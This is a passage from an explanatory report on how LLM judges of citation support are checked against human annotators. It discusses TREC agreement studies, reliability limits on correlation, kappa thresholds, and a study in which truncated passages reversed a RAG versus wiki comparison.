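| Tau for precision, whole systems | 0.884 | 0.792 |
| Tau for recall, whole systems | 0.892 | 0.822 |
| Tau for precision, single answers | 0.470 | 0.611 |
| Tau for recall, single answers | 0.539 | 0.671 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.884 means 94% of system pairs are in the same order, and 0.792 means 90%. When assessors saw the labels, agreement was closer on single answers but not on whole systems. One likely reason is that each system's average covers 14 topics instead of 22, so it varies more by chance.

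### Re-judging the disagreements

To check who was right when GPT-4o and an assessor disagreed, Thakur and colleagues sampled about 15 disagreements from each topic, 537 in all, and had another person label them from scratch. In the from-scratch condition, this person agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the pairs, with the assessor on 31%, and with neither on 18%. In the post-editing condition, the figures were 52%, 37% and 11%.

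In the from-scratch condition, the kappas with the independent person were 0.29 for GPT-4o and −0.03 for the assessors. These values imply that labels assigned at random in this person's proportions would have matched GPT-4o on about 31% of the pairs and the assessor on about 33%. On this sample, the assessors therefore agreed with this person no more often than chance would predict, and GPT-4o agreed much more often.

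This does not mean that the assessors labelled at random. The sample left out every pair on which they and GPT-4o agreed, which was 56% of the total and probably included most of the easy ones. The 51% and 31% are useful only for comparing the two. On the pairs where GPT-4o and the assessor agreed, any match with the independent person would have counted equally for both. Over all 6,742 pairs, GPT-4o would therefore have matched this person more often than the assessors did by about

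0.44 × (0.51 − 0.31) = 0.09

or nine percentage points. (The estimate is approximate because the sample took equal numbers from each topic.) Neither one's overall agreement with this person can be calculated without re-judging some of the pairs on which they agreed.

The result is good evidence that GPT-4o predicted this reader's labels better than the NIST assessors did, but weaker evidence that GPT-4o was right. The reader labelled half of the disputed pairs "full support", while the assessors had labelled 47% of them "no support", and the two may have understood the definitions differently. Only one person re-judged the pairs, so we don't know how often a second would have agreed. The sample also can't reveal citations that GPT-4o and the assessor both got wrong. Arawjo advises choosing the items for human labelling at random because corrections to a judge's scores depend on it, but this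 sample contained only disagreements.

A second language model, Llama 3.1 405B, re-judged the same pairs with GPT-4o's prompt. Its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors in the from-scratch condition. The two models may both have read the passages more carefully, or they may share habits. Each model labelled about half of the disputed pairs "partial", far more than the independent person, who labelled half of them "full".

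The human assessors and GPT-4o were both sometimes clearly wrong. One assessor chose "no support" for a sentence saying that Joe Jonas and Taylor Swift were both 19 when they dated, although the cited passage gives both ages. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors sometimes overlooked evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o sometimes missed the end of the sentence it was checking, and it confused similar terms such as police and security specialists.

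In another example, the assessor chose "full support" for a sentence about Swift dating Harry Styles, although the passage did not contain that information. Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors sometimes relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o labeled this example correctly, but language models also learn many facts about celebrities in training, so a person and a model could easily make the same mistake independently when a sentence states a well-known fact.

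### Later TREC evaluations

Upadhyay and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 on 17 longer queries, with GPT-OSS 120B as the judge and NIST assessors as the human annotators. They report high run-level tau values and call the model a reliable surrogate for people when scoring whole systems. They do not report a kappa for the support labels.

The newer judge was still more generous than the assessors. Among 49 systems that the assessors scored above 0.15 for precision, GPT-OSS scored every one higher, by 14 points on average. The difference ranged from 4 to 31 points, so subtracting a constant would not correct it. The assessors gave one system a precision of 0.49 and GPT-OSS gave it 0.80, which moved it from about 21st place to sixth. The comparison can't show whether the judge was too lenient or the assessors too strict.

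Another TREC 2025 track, DRAGUN, evaluated systems that help readers assess whether news is trustworthy. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) reports that its automatic judge matched the assessors on 86.7% of answer-level labels, with a kappa of 0.50. That judge graded answers against a rubric and did not check citations against their sources.

A third track, RAGTIME, has no human reference labels for support. According to Farzi and colleagues, its official scores come from a grader built on Llama 3.3. They tested judges built on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 against the official scores. Qwen's system rankings were closer to the official ones on the two tracks with human scores, but Llama's were closer on RAGTIME, with a tau of 0.54 against 0.47 on the main measure. Farzi and colleagues attribute this to the shared model family, though Qwen had a slightly higher Pearson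 correlation on RAGTIME. A judge can agree with another model's labels because it is similar to that model, and blinding would not prevent this.

### Independent and shared errors

Errors in the human labels can make a judge look worse or better than it is. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that error rates calculated from imperfect human labels measure how often the judge agrees with the annotator, not how accurate the judge is.

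Suppose 200 of 1,000 citations are unsupported. An annotator catches 180 of them and wrongly flags 40 good citations. A judge catches 160 and also wrongly flags 40. If their errors are unrelated, they will both flag about 146 citations, and the judge will flag another 54 that the annotator passed. If their errors overlap as much as possible, the judge misses all 20 bad citations that the annotator missed and wrongly flags the same 40 good ones. They then both flag 200 citations, and the judge flags none that the annotator passed. The judge's true error rates are the same in both cases, but the measured ones are not:

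| | True value | Measured, unrelated errors | Measured, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 66% | 91% |
| False-flag rate | 5% | 7% | 0% |
| Exact agreement with the annotator | | 87% | 98% |

If the annotator's own error rates are known, it is possible to correct for unrelated errors. Let *b* be the base rate, *c* and *f* the judge's catch and false-flag rates, and *C* and *F* the annotator's. Then

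share that both flag = *C* × *bc* + *F* × (1 − *b*)*f*

share that only the judge flags = (1 − *C*) × *bc* + (1 − *F*) × (1 − *b*)*f*

These are two equations with two unknowns, *bc* and (1 − *b*)*f*. In the example with unrelated errors, the shares are 0.146 and 0.054, and solving the equations recovers the true catch rate of 80% and false-flag rate of 5%. With shared errors, the shares are 0.2 and 0, and the same calculation gives 112% and −3%. Impossible values like these are a warning, but a smaller overlap between the errors would give wrong values that look plausible.

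The correction therefore needs an estimate of how often the annotator is wrong, perhaps from specialists who carefully check a random subset, and some reason to believe that the judge's errors are unrelated to the annotator's. A single set of blinded labels can't provide either.

### How noisy labels limit the correlation

Even a perfect judge can't correlate perfectly with people who make random errors. The usual model treats each human score as a true score plus random error. Reliability is the share of the variance in human scores that comes from differences in the true scores. A perfect judge gives the true scores, and its correlation with the human scores is

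maximum r = √reliability

If the human labels have a reliability of 0.7, the judge's correlation with them can be at most √0.7, or about 0.84. An observed correlation of 0.80 would then be close to the limit, but with nearly error-free labels it would leave much more room for improvement.

If two annotators are equally reliable and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between them equals their reliability, so researchers can estimate reliability by having two people label the same citations. When two such annotators correlate at 0.70, a perfect judge would correlate with either of them at 0.84. A judge that reaches 0.75 therefore still makes errors of its own, which people often miss because it agrees with the annotators better than they agree with each other. Han and colleagues found judges that agreed with annotators more closely than the annotators agreed among themselves. Some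 of these judges may have had no advantage other than making fewer random errors than one person.

Averaging several annotators raises the limit. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how people rate meanings, uses the standard Spearman–Brown formula. If one annotator has reliability *R*, the average of *n* annotators has reliability

*nR* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*R*]

| Annotators averaged | Maximum r if one has reliability 0.7 | Maximum r if one has reliability 0.4 |
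|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

Difficult ratings can require an impractical number of annotators. SCRIBE estimates that a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item when they rate items out of context and 25 to 29 when they rate them in context.

The limit for a perfect judge differs from a typical person's score. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which 80 raters scored 140 recordings of language learners. The average fluency score is so reliable (0.979) that a perfect model could correlate with it at 0.99, while a single trained rater reaches only about 0.62. A model at 0.80 would therefore easily beat one rater but still be far below the limit.

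Random errors in a judge's scores lower the maximum correlation the judge can have with the human labels. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) estimates this maximum as the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the human labels have a reliability of 0.7 and the judge has a reliability of 0.8, the maximum is √(0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.75, even if both measure the same thing.

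Annotator errors also limit the kappa a perfect judge can reach, and the limit depends on the base rate of bad citations. Suppose the annotator catches 90% of bad citations and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. A perfect judge would then have a kappa of 0.82 if 20% of citations are bad, 0.61 if 5% are, and 0.40 if 2% are. A study that required a kappa of 0.70 would reject the perfect judge in the last two cases because of the annotator's mistakes.

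These limits assume that people's errors are random and unrelated to the judge's. A judge that makes the same mistakes as its annotators can exceed the limit, and one that copied their labels would have a correlation of 1. The reliability estimate can also be poor. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of LLM judges against workers' ratings in different occupations, estimates a reliability of 0.093 for its occupation averages, which would limit r to about 0.30. According to the paper, this figure depends on assumptions and mixes differences between raters with differences between the tasks they rated. Having several people rate the same response would separate the two.

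### Majority labels and adjudication

Taking the majority of three labels removes many random mistakes. If each annotator is right 90% of the time on a two-way label and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 97% of the time. At 80% each, it is right 90% of the time. The gain disappears when annotators make the same mistakes. If most people would overlook a key sentence, adding annotators only makes the wrong label look more certain.

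In adjudication, another person, often a specialist, decides the disputed cases. This can work well if the adjudicator reviews disagreements between people before anyone consults the judge. Reviewing disagreements between people and the judge is riskier, because it can only raise the judge's score. The adjudicator will sometimes change a human label to match the judge's, but won't review cases where the human and the judge agree, even if both are wrong.

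The TREC figures show how large this effect can be. GPT-4o matched the assessors on 56% of the from-scratch pairs. Replacing the assessors' labels on the disputed pairs with the independent person's choices would have raised GPT-4o's agreement with the reference labels to about 78%. An adjudicator who picked one of the three labels at random would have raised it to 71%. Most of the increase would therefore have come from relabeling only the disputed pairs, regardless of whether GPT-4o or the assessors were right.

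It is safer to also adjudicate a random sample of the agreed labels, without telling the adjudicator which cases are in dispute. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling speakers' attributes from text, shows annotators the model's output only after they have recorded their first judgment, so agreement can be measured on independent labels. An expert then reviews a subset focused on disagreements, and the expert's labels become the reference. This process found omissions, including one case where the model had marked the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign of a vegetarian speaker and the annotators had not. The improved labels are useful for training or analysis, but the annotators' first labels are a better test of the model's agreement with people.

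### A rater's agreement with itself

Raters can also disagree with themselves. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight models three times each on SummaC, a benchmark in which the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source. The task is close to grading support. They measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle several ratings per item, and accuracy as the average of the accuracies on the two labels:

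| Judge | Self-agreement (alpha) | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

A majority vote over the three runs added 1 to 3 points. Turning off random sampling makes a model give the same answer every time, but a consistent judge can still be wrong about a fifth of the time. Haldar and Hockenmaier say that turning off sampling hurts performance, but the drops were no larger than one standard deviation between runs, so the effect may just be noise.

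Haldar and Hockenmaier also note that the benchmarks have no data on how consistent human raters are with themselves. A researcher can collect some with little effort by slipping a few dozen citations back into an annotator's queue after a week or two. An annotator who makes random errors on a share *e* of two-way labels each time will agree with themselves on (1 − *e*)² + *e*² of them. Agreement of 82% therefore suggests that about 10% of the labels are wrong by chance. An annotator who always misunderstands the same rule would score 100%, so this check finds only random errors.

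The choice of annotators also matters. In SummEval, another benchmark, experts rating the factual consistency of summaries agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.80. Crowdworkers agreed with one another at about 0.5 on every criterion, and alpha between the two groups never exceeded 0.25. A judge can't agree closely with both groups, so researchers have to decide which group's labels it should reproduce.

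### Models that agree with one another

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement among LLM judges than among human raters. GPT-5.4 analyzed 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three LLM judges (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) then compared its reasoning with the court's and rated from 1 to 5 how comprehensive each step was.

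The judges agreed with one another more than the students did, with an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09. But the judges' rank correlations with the students' average score were only 0.16, 0.24 and 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges follow a pattern shared among models instead of human judgment, and they warn against using them to replace people.

The warning is sensible, but the reliability formulas suggest that noise in the students' labels could also explain the low correlations. If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only 0.48. If one LLM judge has a reliability of 0.41, the expected correlation is √(0.41 × 0.23), or about 0.31, even if the models and the students measure the same quality. The observed correlations average 0.24. This calculation is rough, because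 alpha is not quite the same as reliability in these formulas and the correlations use ranks. The results are therefore compatible with judges that share a bias, and also with reasonable judges compared with very noisy labels.

The students were reasonably careful. Their scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, and Raina and colleagues attribute the low alpha to a lack of variety, since most ratings were 4 or 5. All three students and all three judges also ranked the three prompts used to elicit the reasoning in the same order. But correlations are hard to detect when scores vary this little. With the same cases and rating scale, about 24 students would have to rate each response for their average to reach a reliability of 0.7. Adding responses of more varied quality would probably cost less.

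## What published checks of citation judges found

Papers that use a language model to grade citations now often include a small human check, and the results usually look reassuring. The table below compares five. *Verified Misguidance*, *LegalCiteTrust* and *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* check judges of source fidelity, legal authorities and bibliographic errors, respectively. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces each citation error in multi-agent AI research systems to the agent that introduced it. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2025) tests whether the YouTube videos that Gemini 2.5 Pro cites support its claims.

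| Study | What the judge decides | Sample and how it was drawn | Annotators | Blinding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Verified Misguidance* | How faithfully a sentence reflects its source, on five levels | 200 citations: 14 for each of ten models, plus 60 from the three middle levels | Three per item, majority label | Not stated | Kappa 0.86 |
| *LegalCiteTrust* | Whether a legal source exists, is described faithfully and supports the claim | 837 judgments; sampling method not stated | One expert, who also led work on the grading protocol | Not stated | Average kappa 0.82 for labels, 0.87 for scores |
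| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | Whether a video's transcript, title, description and date support a claim | 102 and 101 claims, each set balanced by one judge's verdicts | Two, with separate samples | Not stated | 80% to 95% agreement |
| *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations* | What kind of error a bibliographic field contains | 521 fields, stratified by the judge's label and by field | One | Order of experimental conditions hidden | 80% agreement, kappa 0.67 |
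| Hirsch and colleagues | Which of six labels fits a sentence and its citations | 50 sentences from one system; sampling method not stated | Two per sentence, a third to settle disagreements | Not stated | 76% agreement, kappa 0.62 |

"Not stated" means the annotators may have seen the judge's verdicts, which could have raised their agreement with it. In the TREC study, agreement was much higher when the assessors could see GPT-4o's labels.

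### Why these figures do not rank the judges

The legal judge and the source-fidelity judge had the highest kappas, and Hirsch and colleagues' judge had the lowest. But the judges had different tasks, and some had much harder samples than others.

The BibTeX judge saw only the difficult cases. A rule-based program first compared each field of a reference (author, year, page numbers and so on) with publishers' records, and this settled 93.6% of the fields in the main experiment. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, got the 1,472 that remained. The annotator then labelled a sample of such leftovers and agreed with the judge on 80.4%. If the rule-based labels are all correct, a random sample of all the fields would have given an agreement of about

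0.936 + 0.064 × 0.804 = 0.987

The judge would be no better, but the paper could have reported 99% instead of 80%.

*Verified Misguidance* also made its sample harder to judge than the full data. It rates citations on five levels, from fabricated to fully supported, and most of its 761,495 citations fall at the two ends. The researchers took ten supported and four fabricated citations from each of ten models, then added 20 from each of the three levels in between. A judge is most likely to err on these middle levels, which make up 30% of the sample, so the kappa of 0.86 (interval 0.79 to 0.91) is a fairly strong result. However, that kappa measures agreement across all five levels, while the paper's headline failure rate depends only on whether a citation falls in the lowest two. A claim that states unconditionally what its source hedges is on the third level, so it does not count as a failure.

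*LegalCiteTrust* averages kappa over six kinds of judgment, but the software made 257 of the 837 judgments without a language model, by checking a database to see whether a law exists. The separate results show that kappa can be similar even when exact agreement differs. For the existence of laws, the software's scores matched the expert's 98.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73. For the existence of court cases, they matched 86.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which would be very high for laws because nearly all the cited laws were real.

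Applicability, the paper's term for whether a source backs the claim it is cited for, is the judgment closest to support. The judge gave the same applicability label as the expert on 86% of 204 citations of laws (kappa 0.80) and 96% of 67 citations of cases (kappa 0.92).

The judge may also have agreed with the legal expert more than it would with other experts. A second expert also labelled the citations of laws. The second expert's kappa with the first was 0.73 on whether the report described the law faithfully, lower than the judge's 0.84, and 0.83 on applicability, slightly higher than the judge's 0.80. The first expert had led the refinement of the grading protocol, so the judge's instructions probably reflect how that person reads a citation. The researchers refined the protocol on separate pilot cases, which rules out tuning on the validation sample, but the expert was still a project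 insider, like the two authors who labelled the sample for *Verifiable by Construction*.

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello ran three judges on 11,943 claims and used two samples for the human check. The second annotator found 46 of 101 claims unsupported. Gemini 3 Flash flagged all 46, plus five that the annotator considered supported, which gives 95% agreement and a kappa of about 0.90. But Gemini had flagged half the claims in this sample, a much larger share than the 3.7% to 18.7% that the judges flagged in the full set.

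The perfect catch rate is therefore very uncertain. The annotator found no unsupported claims among the 50 that Gemini 3 Flash had passed, but with a sample of 50, up to 7% of the claims it passes could still be unsupported. If the judge flagged 50 of every 1,000 claims, about 45 of those flags would be right, but up to 67 of the 950 claims it passed could be unsupported. Its catch rate could then be as low as 40% (45 of 112).

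The two annotators also gave quite different pictures of the same judges:

| Judge | Agreement with annotator 1 (102 claims) | Agreement with annotator 2 (101 claims) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.2% | 95.0% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.4% | 94.1% | 11.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 80.4% | 90.1% | 9.7 |

The gap for GPT-5.2 is 12 points, which is probably too large to be due to chance alone. Annotator 1 may have been more lenient, since GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims they accepted, or the first sample may have contained more borderline claims. The samples did not overlap, so the results don't show which explanation is right. The annotators agreed on 87.8% of the 49 claims that both labelled at the start.

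Hirsch and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-5 mini, the hardest task of the five. It has to find every passage in an agent's input that supports a sentence, work out which citations belong to each passage, and then choose among six labels, such as "hallucination" or "insufficient citations". A mistake at any step can produce the wrong label. The annotators were graduate students, and a third person settled their disagreements before the comparison with the judge, which reduces the risk that the judge's labels influenced the human ones. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.71, not far above the judge's 0.62.

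With 50 sentences, however, the interval for that 0.62 runs from about 0.43 to 0.81. All 50 came from a system called AI-Q, although the paper also uses the judge on two others. Hallucinations make up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports and 95% of those in the final reports of TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. A judge that is good at spotting missing citations but poor at spotting invented facts, or the reverse, would therefore do much better on one system than on the other.

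Comparing a judge with a second person avoids some of these problems, because both do the same task on the same items. The BibTeX study had only one annotator, so it does not allow this comparison. *Verified Misguidance* reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 among its three annotators, slightly below the judge's kappa of 0.86 with their majority label. This does not show that the judge is better than a person, because a majority label is easier to agree with than one annotator's labels.

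### Where the thresholds come from

Hirsch and colleagues call both of their kappas "substantial". The word comes from J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch's *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (1977), which gives names to ranges of kappa:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
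| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch created their labels for levels of agreement to discuss one example, in which two neurologists assessed the same patients for multiple sclerosis. They called the divisions between the labels "clearly arbitrary" and did not base them on data or on the consequences of a wrong diagnosis. Researchers have since used the labels widely in other fields.

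The cutoff of 0.40 separates "fair" from "moderate" in these bands. It also appears in Joseph Fleiss's textbook *Statistical Methods for Rates and Proportions* (1981), which treats values below about 0.40 as poor agreement and those above about 0.75 as excellent.

The 0.667 cutoff comes from Klaus Krippendorff's *Content Analysis* (1980), a textbook on coding texts. It recommends relying on variables with reliability above 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.67 and 0.8. In 1996 the computational linguist Jean Carletta passed these cutoffs on to language researchers in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, a short paper that urged them to report kappa. *Verified Misguidance* describes 0.667 as the threshold for substantial agreement and cites Landis and Koch, but their "substantial" band starts at 0.61.

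The 0.70 figure probably comes from psychological testing. Jum Nunnally's *Psychometric Theory* (1978) suggested that a test-score reliability of 0.70 is enough in the early stages of research, but called for at least 0.90 when a decision about a person depends on the score. Reliability in this sense is a different quantity from kappa, so 0.70 has no special meaning for a citation judge.

The BibTeX study's kappa of 0.67 misses the 0.70 cutoff, as that paper acknowledges, but would pass the 0.667 cutoff that *Verified Misguidance* uses. Even that pass is uncertain, because a kappa of 0.665 also rounds to 0.67 and the large-sample interval, about 0.61 to 0.73, contains both cutoffs. Many of the disagreements concern the entry type, the field that records whether a work is a journal article, a conference paper or something else. Without that field, kappa rises to 0.77 and passes both cutoffs.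 Whether the judge is acceptable therefore depends on the choice of cutoff and on whether one field out of nine is counted. Hirsch and colleagues' 0.62 is likewise "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but below Krippendorff's threshold for tentative conclusions.

A cutoff is still useful if researchers choose it before they see the results, because they then can't adjust it to fit them. A cutoff based on the intended use would be better, for example one based on how many false flags an editor has time to review.

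### A judge that failed its check

Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, used such a rule, and the judge failed it. The study compares two ways of answering questions from 24 research papers. The first, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), searches the papers for relevant passages and gives them to a language model. In the second, a model rewrites the papers in advance as linked wiki pages, which an agent browses to find an answer.

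Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the answers for both systems, RAG and the wiki, to the same 13 questions, then split the answers into 466 claims. GPT-5.4 judged the citations for the 373 claims that had one, 132 from RAG and 241 from the wiki. It rated each claim "supported", "partial", "contradicted" or "unsupported", and was instructed to be strict and choose "partial" if any element of a claim went beyond the cited passages.

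In the first run, in May 2026, the wiki scored much better than RAG. The judge marked 40.2% of the wiki's cited claims as supported and 6.2% as unsupported, compared with 18.9% and 34.1% of RAG's. Cochran suggested that rewriting the papers had already divided the evidence into claim-like pieces, which made it easier to cite accurately.

In September, two annotators who were not authors of the paper checked a sample of 100 claims, 50 from each system, spread across the question types. They read each claim with the full passages it cited and used the judge's definitions, including the instruction to be strict. Nobody told them the research question or that the claims came from two systems. Under a rule fixed beforehand, the judge would count as validated only if it agreed with the annotators on whether a claim was supported for at least 70% of claims, with a kappa of at least 0.40. Cochran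 gives no source for either threshold.

| | Agreement with annotator 1 (100 claims) | Agreement with annotator 2 (100 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, first run | 54 (kappa 0.23) | 50 (kappa 0.19) |
| Judge, after correction | 69 (kappa 0.40) | 65 (kappa 0.33) |
| The other annotator | 94 (kappa 0.81) | 94 (kappa 0.81) |
| Approving every claim | 78 (kappa 0) | 82 (kappa 0) |

The last row follows from the annotators' totals, since they called 78 and 82 of the claims supported. Approving every claim would have easily passed the 70% requirement, so the rule also needed the kappa requirement. The row for the other annotator rules out the explanation that the judge did poorly because the claims were too ambiguous for anyone to grade consistently.

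### The 1,500-character cut

The disagreements were very uneven. In the first run, the judge agreed with the annotators on only 17 of the 50 RAG claims. Cochran looked for the reason and found that the scoring script cut every cited passage to its first 1,500 characters before sending it to the judge.

RAG cites passages of about 2,500 characters, while the wiki cites excerpts of about 430. The cut therefore shortened the evidence the judge saw for 128 of RAG's 132 cited claims and for none of the wiki's 241. For 14 of the sampled RAG claims, the judge found no support but both annotators did. The script had shortened a cited passage for all 14, and for 13 the removed text contained key terms from the claim that the remaining text lacked.

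Cochran then had the judge grade the same claims on the full passages, with the same prompt and model:

| Cited claims | RAG, first run | RAG, corrected | Wiki, first run | Wiki, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 18.9% | 53.8% | 40.2% | 41.5% |
| Unsupported | 34.1% | 12.1% | 6.2% | 7.1% |

The wiki had led by 21 points on supported claims and now trailed by 12. Language models' verdicts vary somewhat between runs, so Cochran also reran the RAG claims with the cut still in place. That changed 19 of the 132 verdicts and moved the supported rate only to 22.7%. Removing the cut changed 57 verdicts, so random variation between runs cannot explain the reversal.

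A consistency test would not have revealed the problem. On unchanged inputs, the judge repeated 86% of its verdicts for RAG and 90% for the wiki, even though it agreed with people on only about half of the sampled claims. The human check revealed the problem because the annotators read the full passages. If they had read the same shortened text as the judge, they would probably have rejected many of the same claims, and the judge would have looked better. Measuring agreement separately for each system is another easy safeguard, and here it would have shown that the problem was with RAG.

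The annotators did not check the earlier step, in which Claude Opus 4.7 split the answers into claims and assigned the citations. The model received only the first 600 characters of each source, and Cochran did not rerun the step. Because the model takes the citations from the answer's wording, the shortened sources may have done little harm, but nobody has measured the effect.

### Strictness about "partial"

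The corrected judge was still much harsher than the annotators. In the first run, the judge labeled 40 of the 100 sampled claims "partial", while one annotator used that label for ten claims and the other for three. After the correction, whenever the judge and an annotator still disagreed about whether a claim was supported, the annotator had accepted the claim and the judge had called it "partial" or, in a few cases, "contradicted".

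That is enough to work out the judge's error rates, treating every verdict other than "supported" as a flag. Annotator 1 accepted 78 claims and disagreed with the judge on 31, all in the same direction, so the judge passed 78 − 31 = 47 claims and flagged 53:

| | Annotator 1: not supported | Annotator 1: supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 22 | 31 | 53 |
| Judge passes | 0 | 47 | 47 |
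| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The judge's catch rate is 100% and its false-flag rate is 40%. With annotator 2's labels, the judge catches all 18 unsupported claims and wrongly flags 35 of 82, or 43%. Both annotators accepted all 47 claims that the judge passed. An editor could use this judge by checking only the claims it flags, although more than half of the flags would be false alarms. Its supported rate is far too low to publish as an estimate of the rate people would find.

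It isn't clear whether the judge or the annotators were right. Both were instructed to be strict and to mark a claim as partial if any element of it went beyond the passages. The judge may have applied this literally, while the annotators let small additions pass, as most readers would. If so, the judge followed the written definition more closely, and that definition is stricter than the everyday meaning of support. The judge also made plain mistakes. In the first run, it marked a hazard ratio of 1.38 as contradicting a cited figure of 1.37, although the cited table contains both numbers, for two definitions of the outcome, and the answer had reported both correctly.

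It is also unclear whether the judge is equally strict with both systems. It rated 51.0% of the wiki's cited claims as partial, compared with 31.1% of RAG's. If people would have accepted most of those claims, the judge's strictness lowers the wiki's score more than RAG's, and RAG's 12-point lead may be due to the judge rather than better citations.

### The missing adjudication

Cochran had planned to have the annotators' disagreements adjudicated but did not do so, and the study therefore reports each annotator separately.

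Different rulings on the six claims the annotators disagreed about would not have changed the outcome of the first run, because the judge would still have matched the final labels on only 49 to 55 of the 100 claims. The corrected judge would have matched 64 to 70, and 70 is just enough to meet the first part of the rule.

The judge flagged all six disputed claims, so it would pass if an adjudicator rejected every one but fail if the adjudicator accepted even one. If all six were rejected, agreement would be 70% and kappa about 0.42. Annotator 1 rejected five of the six and annotator 2 accepted those five, so the result depends mostly on which annotator the adjudicator agreed with.

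The judge agreed with the annotators on 69% of the 100 claims, with a confidence interval from 59% to 77%. One more match would have changed the result under the rule, but it would not have made the judge trustworthy. The annotators agreed with each other 94% of the time, and the gap between the two rates is much larger than sampling error can explain.

### Passage lengths and blinding

The annotators could have guessed that there were two systems, because RAG's passages are so much longer than the wiki's that a single length cutoff would assign 97% of the sampled items to the right system. But the annotators did not know that the study was comparing systems or which one it was expected to favor, so there is no particular reason to suspect that they favored either.

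Passage length can affect the labels even if annotators don't guess which system they are judging. Long passages take more effort to read, and the TREC assessors sometimes missed evidence in the middle or at the end of them. If these annotators did the same, they would have marked some of RAG's claims unsupported by mistake. Showing passages of similar length would have improved the blinding, but shortening the long ones would have brought back the original error.

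### What the annotators found about the two systems

The annotators' labels do not show that either system cites better. Both annotators judged 78% of RAG's claims supported. For the wiki, annotator 1 also judged 78% supported, and annotator 2 judged 86%. With 50 claims per system, annotator 1's equal scores are consistent with a true difference of about 16 points in either direction.

The gap in unsupported claims was larger. Both annotators marked 16% of RAG's claims unsupported, against 6% and 10% of the wiki's. A conventional test gives *p*-values of 0.11 and 0.37. The test Cochran had fixed in advance gives 0.049, just under the usual cutoff, and 0.28. But that test adjusts for the sample covering a good part of the 373 cited claims, so its results apply only to those claims. The conventional test is more suitable for choosing between the systems, because that choice depends on future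 answers. Both tests also treat claims from the same answer as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Cochran's study contains yet another measure of citation quality. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated whole answers from 1 to 10 for how well their claims traced back to the sources. The rank correlation between the two models' ratings was 0.04, or practically zero. They did much better on a more concrete question, whether an answer connects findings from at least two papers, where the correlation was 0.81. Putting all the measures side by side shows how much the winner depends on the grader:

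| Measure | RAG | Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole answers (1 to 10) | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole answers (1 to 10) | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5.4, cited claims supported, passages cut | 18.9% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.4, cited claims supported, full passages | 53.8% | 41.5% |
| Annotator 1, sampled claims supported | 78% | 78% |
| Annotator 2, sampled claims supported | 78% | 86% |

Cochran withdrew the claim that the wiki cites more accurately, along with the explanation for it and the recommendation based on it. The study also tested a third system, a version of RAG that breaks each question into smaller ones before searching. The cut had affected 200 of this system's 219 cited claims, and the correction raised its supported rate from 19.2% to 32.4%, still the lowest of the three. The human check included none of this system's claims, so it is unknown how much of its low score comes from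 the judge's strictness.

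## From agreement on labels to error rates and rankings

Most papers use a citation judge to report a rate, such as the share of a system's citations that are unsupported, or to rank several systems. A judge can agree with people on most citations and still get the rate or the ranking wrong.

Every mistake lowers agreement. But a false flag raises the reported rate of bad citations and a miss lowers it, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. As shares of all citations,

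exact agreement = 1 − (false flags + misses)

reported rate − true rate = false flags − misses

A judge with 90% exact agreement may report the right citation error rate, or one up to 10 points too high or too low.

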